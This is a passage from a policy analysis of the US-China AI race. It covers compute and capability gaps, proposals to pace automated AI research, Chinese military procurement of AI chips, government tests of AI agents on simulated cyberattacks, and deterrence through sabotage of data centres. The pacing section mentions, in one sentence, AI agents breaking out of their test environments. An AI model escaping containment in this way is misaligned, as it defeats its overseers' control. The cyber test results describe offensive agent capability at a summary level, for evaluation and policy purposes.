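| Both | 6 | 21 | 52 |

With equal compute, the rival reaches every level exactly six months after the leader, and the gap in progress grows only because both are speeding up. The compute edge adds far more, and after two years the two advantages together are worth 52 months of progress, compared with 45 if their separate effects were added. On these assumptions, a country choosing between a six-month lead and a 3.5-fold compute edge would do better with the compute edge if the race lasted a year or more, and with the lead if it ended within four or five months.

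The example leaves out copying, which would change the result a lot. If the rival could always learn everything the leader had known six months earlier, it would be 15 months of progress behind after one year and 27 after two. The example also leaves out the growing difficulty of research, which would shrink the compute edge over time, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

### Could China pool its chips?

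If the Chinese government took research automation seriously, it could put the country's best chips into one project. In its forecast, AI Futures Project assumed that China had 15% of the world's advanced compute and would gather 10% of the world's total in a single national project by 2027, while the leading American company had 15–20%. The American company would then have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, so under the square-root rule it would do research only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

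Estimates for late 2026 give a similar answer. If the United States has three-quarters of the world's compute and 8.1 times as much as China, China has about 9%. A project that pooled two-thirds of China's compute would have 6% of the world's total, while OpenAI has roughly 8–11%. If only China's top five developers pooled their compute, they would have 650,000 B300-equivalents to OpenAI's 1.8 million, making OpenAI 1.7 times as fast.

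Parrack writes that if China put half its compute into research, each American frontier laboratory could match it with a small fraction of its own compute. This can be true only if Chinese laboratories keep working separately. Half of China's compute is roughly 0.7 to 1.1 million B300-equivalents, and if that were pooled in one project, OpenAI would need 40–60% of its total compute to match it.

Pooling compute for research is also easier than pooling it for a single training run, because thousands of small experiments and automated researchers can run in different data centres on different kinds of chips. Huawei's slow links between sites therefore matter less. Chinese companies would also stop repeating each other's experiments. But ByteDance and Alibaba would have to take chips from paying customers and share their methods with competitors. Chip estimates for late 2026 still show Chinese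 compute spread over many companies. The United States could also pool its compute, which would restore its eight- or ninefold advantage.

### Stolen models and methods

Theft threatens the capability lead more directly, and Parrack says American laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a state.

China would still need compute to run a stolen American model. If obtaining the best American model brought the two sides level today, the American laboratory, with 3.5 times the compute, would progress 1.9 times as fast. It would regain a lead worth six months of Chinese progress in under seven months (6 / 0.9 = 6.7). The same applies to stolen methods if they make both sides equally efficient. Epoch AI notes that a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold when both sides benefit equally from a method, although catching up can make it easier to overtake the leader later.

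This defence fails if the thefts continue. A rival that steals every new model needs little original research, and the leader's faster research then speeds up both sides. The defence also fails if a stolen model is good enough for the rival's purpose, since regaining the lead seven months later doesn't undo what the rival did with it. Only better security can prevent the damage, because a compute edge just limits how long it lasts.

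### Can the United States afford to slow down?

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. After AI agents broke out of their test environments that summer, the heads of several companies also called for a slower pace. Parrack assumes the safety case for pacing is sound and asks whether the United States would lose to China if it slowed down. He defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by limiting the compute laboratories use for it, while people keep using existing models.

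He answers that the country has room to pace its research, because its real advantage is several years of compute rather than a few months of research. An American laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute could match the rival's research speed with 29% of its chips. It could instead keep twice the rival's research compute, continue extending its lead and use the rest for safety and security. Pacing might not slow progress if it prevents setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Compute not used for research would still be useful, for example to run AI workers in the economy or the armed forces.

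Whether this holds depends on how strict the limit is. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate their proposal with a laboratory that spends 64% of its compute on improving its models, and suggest a cap of 15%. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would reserve 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5%. Its forecast assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would. Applied to OpenAI's 1.8 million B300-equivalents, and compared with a Seed that spends half of its 350,000 on research, the square-root rule gives:

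| Share of OpenAI's compute that advances capabilities | B300-equivalents | Research speed compared with Seed |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 1,150,000 | 2.6 |
| 15% | 270,000 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 180,000 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 90,000 | 0.7 |

A 15% cap would leave OpenAI slightly faster than its strongest Chinese competitor, so Parrack's conclusion still holds. The stricter limits would use up the whole advantage. If China put half of its national compute into one project, even an uncapped OpenAI would be at most 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI therefore has room for pacing against the Chinese industry as it is now, but much less against a pooled one. That room also depends on the export controls. In Rhodium Group's most favourable scenario for China, the national ratio falls to three by 2030. If the gap between laboratories shrank in proportion, from 3.5 to 1.3, OpenAI could hardly slow down without losing its speed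 advantage.

Supporters of pacing reply that slower American research would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and fewer new methods to steal. The measured lag is some evidence for this, because it is shorter than the compute gap alone would produce. But this argument holds only while China is behind. Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, and they say a year is probably not enough to make one safe. They want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

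AI Futures Project also suggests that laboratories be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research. With Chinese models five or six months behind, American researchers would have weaker assistants than the newest ones in China, unless China adopted the same rule. The Americans would still have more copies of their assistants, which would help most with routine tasks.

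Any limit would need good definitions, because researchers move compute to whatever remains allowed. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August, the compute allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed compute went to other models, so total use in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

Others accept less of Parrack's case. The Institute for Progress (IFP) prefers to prepare now and slow down only if automated research crosses thresholds for serious risk. It notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. It wants Washington to lengthen the American lead first, through tighter chip controls, action against distillation and better protection of model parameters. In Anthropic's more pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese companies catch up because the United States leaves loopholes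 in the controls. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency, looks at a similar lead and compute ratio and argues that Americans should pull further ahead.

Some safety measures, such as required tests for dangerous abilities, cost too little to noticeably slow a laboratory. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit organisations that run such tests, cost about $5 million and $15 million a year. Together that is well under 1% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. This argument does not extend to a cap on research compute.

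Slowing down would be much less risky for the United States under an agreement with China than alone, but the US compute edge makes an agreement harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Cutting research compute by the same percentage in both countries would be such a deal, because US laboratories would keep their 3.5-fold edge over Chinese ones. Equal absolute limits would remove that edge, but they would also remove Parrack's reason for thinking that the United States can risk slowing down. Salib therefore wants Washington to be ready to threaten China with "throttling", which the United States would give up in exchange for a mutual slowdown.

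## Procurement records and cyber tests: which gap matters for military use

Chips that a country doesn't use for research can run AI systems for its armed forces. Military jobs differ in how many chips they need and how good the models have to be. A drone that has to recognise a vehicle can't run a model the size of Kimi K3 on board, and an engineer who simulates the airflow around a missile may not need a language model.

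| Military use | Need for the best model | Need for a lot of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Small models on drones and sensors | low | low |
| Language models for staff work and intelligence | moderate | low for text, high for video |
| Software agents for cyber operations | high for hard tasks | high for many tasks at once |
| Computation for weapons research | low | high |

### Drones, staff work and weapons research

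A model on a drone has to run on a chip that the drone can power, often without a connection to a data centre. Training such a model takes far less compute than training a frontier language model, so for drones neither lag holds China back much, and manufacturing capacity matters more. Chan told Congress that putting AI into physical machines suits China's strengths in manufacturing and electronics, and that American robotics companies may struggle to match China's scale of production. Chan was describing civilian robots and vehicles, but military drones need many of the same batteries and sensors.

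Staff work includes translating, summarising and drafting documents. A slightly older model can do most of this, and it needs few chips. Sixteen H100s running at 10% of their top speed can generate about 2 billion tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model, which is nearly 200,000 tokens for each of 10,000 officers. For text work, the quality of the model is therefore a tighter limit than the number of chips, though not a severe one.

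Intelligence agencies also have to process video and sensor data, which can take far more compute. When the Pentagon started Project Maven, an early effort to adopt AI, it found its existing computers completely unsuited to the work, according to CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. The military lacked suitable chips even though the United States had plenty at the time. A national total is therefore a poor measure of what the armed forces can use on a given day.

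Weapons engineers simulate structures, airflow or radar reflections, and a faster computer lets them test more designs in more detail. Compute therefore limits this work more than AI capability does. But these simulations often need more precise arithmetic than AI models do, and many run on ordinary processors, so the American lead of 8.1 to one in AI compute is a poor measure of the gap in weapons research.

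### What the Chinese military has asked for

Most public evidence about how China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), uses AI comes from procurement records. These are notices in which a unit asks suppliers for something or announces who won a contract. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the requests with keywords and a language model, then read a large subset themselves.

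The PLA wanted systems to predict political unrest, detect ships and submarines, recognise faces and make deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. None of the requests was for a major weapons system, most budgets were small, and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the PLA was trying out many ideas cheaply.

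Later records name particular models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request from a PLA unit for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, draft documents, compare images and analyse flight paths. Other requests mentioned models from Alibaba and iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated DeepSeek use and only one that mentioned Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of documents in six months that requested DeepSeek-based tools. The counts probably differ because the researchers searched different sets of records.

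By 2026 the PLA had looked into running a wider range of models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax) on isolated internal networks to write software and operate agents, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a news summary of a report by two US House committees. Because the developers publish their models' parameters, a military unit can run them without sending the developers any data.

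McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's commercial laboratories would also slow the PLA, since those laboratories make the country's best models. This is true for tasks that need the best model, but the PLA doesn't always request it. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s to research electromagnetic and infrared modelling using a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek had published the much stronger R1 four months earlier, and sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold it at 8 bits per parameter. A six-month lag at the frontier was probably not this laboratory's main problem.

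### American chips in the records

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025 in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). More than 540 of them named a specific AI chip. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The A100 and H100 kept appearing after the United States banned their sale to China.

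The records from 2026 are more specific about prices. Reuters reviewed 26 of them for *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). In October, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), or about $61,500 per chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of $40,000 for the much faster B300. In January, the university's cybersecurity school had also signed two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune models and train them with reinforcement learning. If each contract covered one server, the price was about $1.50 per chip-hour, no more than Denain and Wu assumed for ordinary commercial rentals. The controls seem to have made these chips expensive to buy but not, at least in January, to rent.

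Some purchases were for the kind of computation weapons research needs. Baptista reports that an institute at a Chinese university paid 375,000 yuan in April for computing services with at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluids. According to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA unit asked in July 2024 for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer that also had V100s or A100s. A machine with 10,000 processor cores would need about six weeks to deliver that. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that another institution under American sanctions has continued to buy Nvidia products.

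The largest contract WireScreen found was worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million), for a cluster of 474 nodes at the National University of Defense Technology. That is 835,000 yuan per node, enough to buy two H200s or nine A100s at the prices universities paid in 2026, so the cluster can't have held more than a few thousand chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A military institution with such a cluster could train a respectable model of its own, but not one near the late-2026 frontier.

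### What a tender does not prove

A tender shows only that a buyer wanted the chips. It may have drawn no bids, and WireScreen found failed tenders and suppliers who couldn't get the chips. An award is better evidence, because Chinese law requires the buyer to check that the supplier can deliver before announcing the winner. The purchases Baptista describes at Northwestern Polytechnical were awards, but even an award doesn't prove that the chips arrived or that a system built on them works.

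A military buyer does not always have a military purpose. Northwestern Polytechnical's management school, for example, bought the two H200s. The PLA is also interested in using commercial AI to write medical records, according to the summary of the House report. Probasco and colleagues had no information on how well any of the requested systems performed. They also did not cite individual documents, which are no longer online, so outsiders can't easily check their interpretation.

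The records can also understate military use, since they exclude classified purchases. The PLA publishes requests partly to reach companies that haven't worked with it before, so small experiments are probably overrepresented. McFaul and Bresnick say their data can't show how many American chips the PLA uses.

According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia responded to one study by saying that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, and that the number in the procurement documents was minuscule by comparison. If each of WireScreen's 322 mentions of the four Nvidia chip models stood for 100 chips, a generous assumption, the total would be about 32,000, or about 1% of the compute ChinaTalk estimated for China as a whole. But a hundred thousand chips is the scale of a frontier training run, and the PLA can download a model that someone else has trained. The US-China Economic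 and Security Review Commission's annual report, described in AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), found that the PLA still wanted American chips because Chinese ones trail them.

Small orders are also the hardest for export controls to stop. A rule that halves China's compute may force Moonshot to postpone a model, but a university that wants 24 chips can still find a supplier.

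### Cyber tests: newer models and larger budgets

Cyber operations depend more on the best model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests agents on security tasks and estimates each model's time horizon much as METR does, but for a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found in February 2026 that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, this time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, so these tests can no longer measure its limit.

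The same model also does better with more tokens. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives time horizons at two budgets:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
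|---|---|---|
| A recent frontier model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| The frontier in mid-2026 | 2 hours | 14 hours |

The weaker model did better with the large budget than the frontier did with the small one, so extra compute can partly make up for an older model. Twenty times as many tokens made the weaker model's time horizon six times as long, which is what one would expect if the horizon grew with the budget to the power of 0.6. On that assumption, a rival can make up for its capability lag on a given task by multiplying its budget as follows:

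budget multiple = (growth of the frontier's time horizon during the lag)^(1/0.6)

If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 2.4-fold in six months, and a rival six months behind needs 4.4 times as many tokens. AISI found that progress over the past year was about 60% faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. At that faster rate, the horizon would double about every three months, and the rival would need ten times as many tokens.

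On hard tasks, the two gaps multiply. A rival that has an eighth of the leader's compute and needs 4.4 to 10 times as many tokens per task can complete only 1/35 to 1/80 as many tasks. This estimate is rough because the exponent comes from one model at two budgets. It also assumes that both sides use the same amount of compute per token.

Tokens from Chinese models are often cheaper, which could narrow the gap a lot on easy tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on tasks both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave $12.50 and $0.28. If these prices reflected only compute, China could complete more easy tasks than the United States by using DeepSeek's model. But they also reflect profit margins, so the true advantage is probably much smaller.

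Extra tokens don't help if the model can't get past some step. In the simulated attack on a company network, UK AISI and CAISI gave every model the same limit of 100 million tokens, but GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of 32 on average, six steps behind K3 and far behind the best American models. A country also can't always replace one long attempt with many short ones. No model completed this attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so ten agents with 3 million tokens each would probably have failed. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* explains that successful attempts at a given task use similar numbers of tokens, so a short attempt rarely succeeds by luck.

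Any government can afford a single attempt. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Against one difficult target, a better model therefore matters more than extra compute. Compute becomes the tighter limit when a country wants to run many agents at once, whether to attack networks or to find and fix weaknesses in its own. China has substantial capacity even for that. When Z.ai served GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips in August, it processed over 3 trillion tokens a day, enough for 30,000 daily runs of 100 million tokens, though with a small model.

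### How far behind China is in cyber

AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025. The lags were shorter on narrow tasks and longest on simulated networks, where an agent has to sustain a plan over many steps.

The next model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), GLM-5.3, drew more attention. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the Select Committee on China, cited this result when it rejected the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months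 behind in cybersecurity.

Five months is close to six, and a broader measure doesn't support the committee. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The committee's point about the word "safely" is stronger. On scaling01's trend, Z.ai would match Mythos Preview in general ability after 8.8 months, but it came close in this one skill in about five. A defender who had counted on the longer period would have had less time than expected to repair software.

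The House report also describes visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit, most recently in August. Nobody outside the meetings knows what they discussed, and the PLA wouldn't need the company's help to run a model whose parameters are public.

None of these tests shows how well an agent would do against a real military network. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the agent starts with access to the network.

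### Does nine times the compute mean nine times as many AI workers?

Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers, because it has nine times the compute. In a conflict, it could put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. Parrack adds that if China put half of its compute into research and American laboratories used the same amount for theirs, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for deployment.

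The second figure is correct if the United States matches Chinese research once. Let China have 1 unit of compute and the United States 9. Each spends 0.5 on research, which leaves 8.5 and 0.5:

(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17

But Parrack has each American laboratory match all of China's research. If *n* laboratories each use 0.5 units, the ratio of US to Chinese deployment is (9 − 0.5*n*) / 0.5, or 18 − *n*. With five laboratories, it falls to 13. It stays at 17 if five American laboratories each match one of five equal Chinese ones, since together they then use 0.5 units. The US advantage in deployment is large in every version, so this correction doesn't undermine Parrack's argument.

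The assumption that compute converts directly into workers is more doubtful. Memory bandwidth is the better measure for agents that write a lot of text, and by that measure the leading American developers' advantage is 6.2 to one instead of 10.5 to one. If the national ratio shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from nine to one to about five to one. It would fall further if Chinese models needed less compute per task. A capability lag would increase the American advantage, because weaker agents need more tokens or fail.

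A numerical advantage also helps defenders less than the comparison of attackers and defenders suggests, because an attacker can choose one weak network, while defenders have to protect all of them, including those of companies that haven't bought any AI defence. Most importantly, the nine-to-one ratio compares two whole countries, and it applies to their armed forces only if both give the same share of their compute to military work.

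### Putting the military first

A country with much less compute can still have more of it for military use. Suppose China has an eighth of the American total and gives 10% of it to its military, while the United States gives 1%. China's military then has 1.25% of the American total, or 1.25 times as much as the American military. In general,

military compute ratio = rival's military share / (leader's military share × leader's total compute advantage)

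With an eightfold difference in total compute, China needs eight times the American share to draw level:

| US share for military use | Chinese share needed to match it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 12.5% | 100% |

These shares are illustrative, since neither government publishes the real ones. The calculation resembles CSIS's argument that concentrated compute matters more than national totals, but it is easier to apply to military agents than to a frontier training run. Agents can run in many separate data centres and on different kinds of chips, so the government wouldn't have to gather the chips in one place.

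To get a tenth of China's compute, the military would have to take it from existing users. That share is roughly 140,000 to 220,000 B300-equivalents, more than the average for the country's five leading developers. China's total includes an estimated 670,000 B300-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, where a foreign host could monitor secret work or cut it off. If the military used only chips inside China, it would need 14–19% of them. If a company uses 80% of its compute to serve customers and 20% for research, losing a tenth of its total compute from the research share would cut its research compute in half.

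Such a reallocation is most feasible in a war or serious crisis, when the government can commandeer data centres and accept that some chatbots will stop working. It would go faster if the PLA had already tested its models on isolated networks, as the records suggest it is trying to do. Reallocation is much less attractive as a permanent policy, because China would fall further behind in the research that produces its next models.

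The United States could also erase China's advantage by raising its own share only slightly, from 1% to 1.25%, which would match China's 10%. It could do this quickly only if its military already had secure data centres and contracts that let it take over commercial chips. China would keep its advantage until the increase was complete, which might be enough in a short conflict but not in a long one.

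Public records contain no sign that China has made anything like this commitment. Even the generous count of WireScreen's records came to about 1% of Chinese compute, spread over several years. However, a large secret programme would not appear in these records.

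## Strategic models: which gap matters for deterrence

Deterrence here means persuading a rival not to attack, sabotage or race for a decisive lead. It works if the rival's leaders believe they would lose more by acting than by holding back. The capability lag affects how much warning they get of a breakthrough in the leading country. The compute volume lag affects how fast the leading country can use the breakthrough, and how well each side's programme would survive an attack. Governments can't see each other's secret AI programmes, so they have to act on estimates, and a wrong estimate of either gap could start a conflict.

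### A breakthrough and the compute to use it

Suppose an American laboratory builds a model that can design much better weapons, and that China, with the same model, would need 24 months to finish a design. The time the United States needs depends on its compute:

| American compute | Months needed if the work divides perfectly among AI agents | Months needed if speed grows with the square root of compute |
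|---|---|---|
| Equal to China's | 24 | 24 |
| 8.1 times China's | 3.0 | 8.4 |

A Chinese laboratory six months behind matches the model in month six, and China then needs 24 months, until month 30, to finish the work. If the two countries have equal compute, the United States has done a quarter of the work by month six. If the United States has 8.1 times as much compute and the work divides perfectly, it finished three months earlier. With the same advantage under the square-root rule, it is about 70% done. If China stole the model on the first day, it would have no capability lag but would still need 24 months to do the work.

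China can interrupt this work only if it notices the breakthrough in time. A follower close to the frontier is more likely to notice, because its researchers understand what the leader is attempting and may soon get similar results. Secrecy leaves less time to respond. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, half the length of a three-month project.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

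The best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage a rival's bid to dominate the world with such a system. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to sabotage its own project. They called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

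MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, which rests on retaliation after an attack. A state practising MAIM would disrupt a rival's project before it was finished. It could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally fire missiles at data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect such attacks to work because data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

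They suggest tying the threat to "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research rather than research by people with AI assistants. They also want states to discuss which projects they would attack, start with mild sabotage as a signal, and inspect each other's data centres.

### Sabotage when one side has ten times the compute

A volume lead makes the leader harder to stop. At the current compute ratio of 8.1 to 1, a saboteur would have to destroy 88% of American compute to bring the United States down to China's level. Stopping one training run takes much less destruction, but the leader can restart the run elsewhere. If a final run takes a twentieth of a laboratory's annual compute, the laboratory could lose three-quarters of its chips and repeat the run with a fifth of what remained. The average top-five Chinese developer would need 69% of its annual compute for a run of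 the size OpenAI can carry out, so losing half its chips would leave it with too little annual compute for that run.

Destroyed chips are also easier to replace while production is growing. If the American stock is 100 units and growing 2.9-fold a year, and an attack destroys 40% of it but chip production continues as planned, the stock is back at its old level in less than four months. After a year it is 250 units instead of 290, which puts the United States less than two months behind schedule. These estimates assume that the country has enough buildings and power for the new chips. Stopping the supply of new chips for six months would set it back six months, so the factories are a better target than the data centres.

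Retaliation would hurt the follower more. If the United States has 81 units of compute, China has 10 and each destroys 5 of the other's, the ratio of US to Chinese compute rises from about 8 to about 15. MAIM is hardly mutual if only one programme can survive an exchange of sabotage.

This strengthens an objection by Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, which Hendrycks and Khoja set out in their reply. Rehman and colleagues argue that a country told to stop its project or lose it would lose the project either way, so it might as well continue. A leader with plenty of spare chips has even less reason to stop, because an attack would only delay it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is still useful against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and refusing all demands for inspection would reveal its intentions. But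 a leader with ten times the compute can afford the protection more easily.

If better protection made cyberattacks and covert sabotage ineffective, a state could threaten only missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls a dangerously unstable situation. The leader could unintentionally cause this by using some of its extra compute for AI agents that defend its networks.

Critics have also asked whether any state would be sure enough to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that a country only months ahead could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a few months into an overwhelming lead. This is more plausible if the leader also has far more compute, because its lead then grows much faster.

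David Abecassis, another critic, thinks recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. A growing stock of chips is an even vaguer trigger than recursion, because the leader can add data centres month after month and no single one justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that vague threats can work, since American generals have never specified how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response. Such threats can deter attacks on power grids, which everyone recognises as hostile, but new data centres mostly serve ordinary customers.

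In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that Beijing would foresee ruin from a purely American superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then delay the project by at least half a year through sabotage, and a 60% chance that Washington would give way. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. The figures are one person's judgement. Delaney also notes that Beijing might prefer to copy American advances quickly rather than attack. That would be reasonable if Beijing watched only the capability lag, but if it watched the volume lag, it might fear losing even with equally good models.

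Other RAND researchers propose making the race less dangerous without threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, regards MAIM as a threat of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) Their strategy suits a country with a large lead in compute volume, which can spread its chips over many sites. It does less to reassure China, whose leaders would face a programme they could neither match nor stop.

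### RAND's model of lasting leads

How much a rival should fear an early lead in AGI depends on whether the lead would last. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built an economic model of this question for RAND. Two blocs, a leader and a follower, produce goods with capital, human labour and AI. Sytsma tracks how good each bloc's AI is (technology), how widely the bloc uses it (deployment) and how much hardware it has to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means parity and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Once the initial head start has faded, the gaps in technology (*x*), deployment (*z*) and hardware (*h*) change as follows:

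dx/dt = λ₁x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μy + λ₃h

Here *y* is the gap in income. If λ₁ is negative, the follower catches up in technology by copying, and a value of −0.14 halves the gap every five years. If λ₁ is positive, better AI helps build better AI, so the technology gap tends to widen on its own. The other symbols describe how much a bloc learns from running AI at scale (β), how strongly better technology leads to wider use (ρ), how strongly a hardware shortage limits use (τ), and how much extra income goes into new hardware (μ).

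A lead can grow even if technology spreads. While hardware is plentiful, this happens when

βρ > λ₁λ₂

In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are 0.9 and both λ's are −0.2. The product of β and ρ is 0.81 and the product of the λ's is 0.04, so learning and use reinforce each other faster than copying closes the gap. In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λ's are −0.25, and the gap closes because 0.005 is less than 0.0625. When hardware is scarce, a different feedback loop dominates, in which income buys chips, the chips run more AI, and the bloc earns and learns more from it. The leader can then keep its lead in compute volume even though the follower keeps copying its technology.

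Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with random parameters and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In about a fifth, the two blocs moved back towards parity. In the rest, the blocs diverged more slowly, and the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average.

About half of the simulations reached the hundredfold gap, but that share is not a probability, because it depends heavily on the range chosen for λ₁. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of simulations, or roughly 2,500. Of those, 1,942 (78%) reached the gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 (about 5%) did, nearly all of them through the hardware loop. The result therefore depends on whether a technology lead reinforces itself. The measured capability lag gives no sign of this yet, because it has no clear upward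 trend.

In Sytsma's simulations, a longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the follower could recover. With fast investment, the share of simulations with a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a 24-month one, while the share returning to parity stayed near 20%. The largest hardware head start simulated was about sevenfold (a log gap of about 2). The current American hardware lead is 8.1 to one (a log gap of 2.09), so the United States already starts at the top of that range.

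Sytsma also let the follower intervene once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" attacks the leader's access to hardware and its technical progress together, while "ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can sell its AI. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented:

| Policy | Technology lead feeds itself | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
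| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped the follower. With a self-reinforcing lead, strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps when the follower began early, twice as many as when it began at the fivefold mark. China is the follower here, and it can't use export rules to ration American chips. Its nearest equivalents would be limits on rare earths, sabotage or pressure on chip factories.

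The model leaves out war, alliances and loss of control over AI, and Sytsma assumes that AI can replace any human worker. Sytsma also warns that a large economic lead doesn't by itself let a country coerce others. The results are better evidence about which feedback loops to watch than about how likely dominance is.

### Why a country might act early

If a follower's chances of stopping the leader shrink with time, it has a reason to act now. Suppose a government expects to keep a share *p* of what is at stake if it confronts its rival today, at a cost of *c*. If it waits, there is a probability *q* that the rival's AI becomes decisive and it loses everything. Otherwise its position stays as it is. Confrontation looks better when

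p − c > (1 − q) × p, or q > c / p

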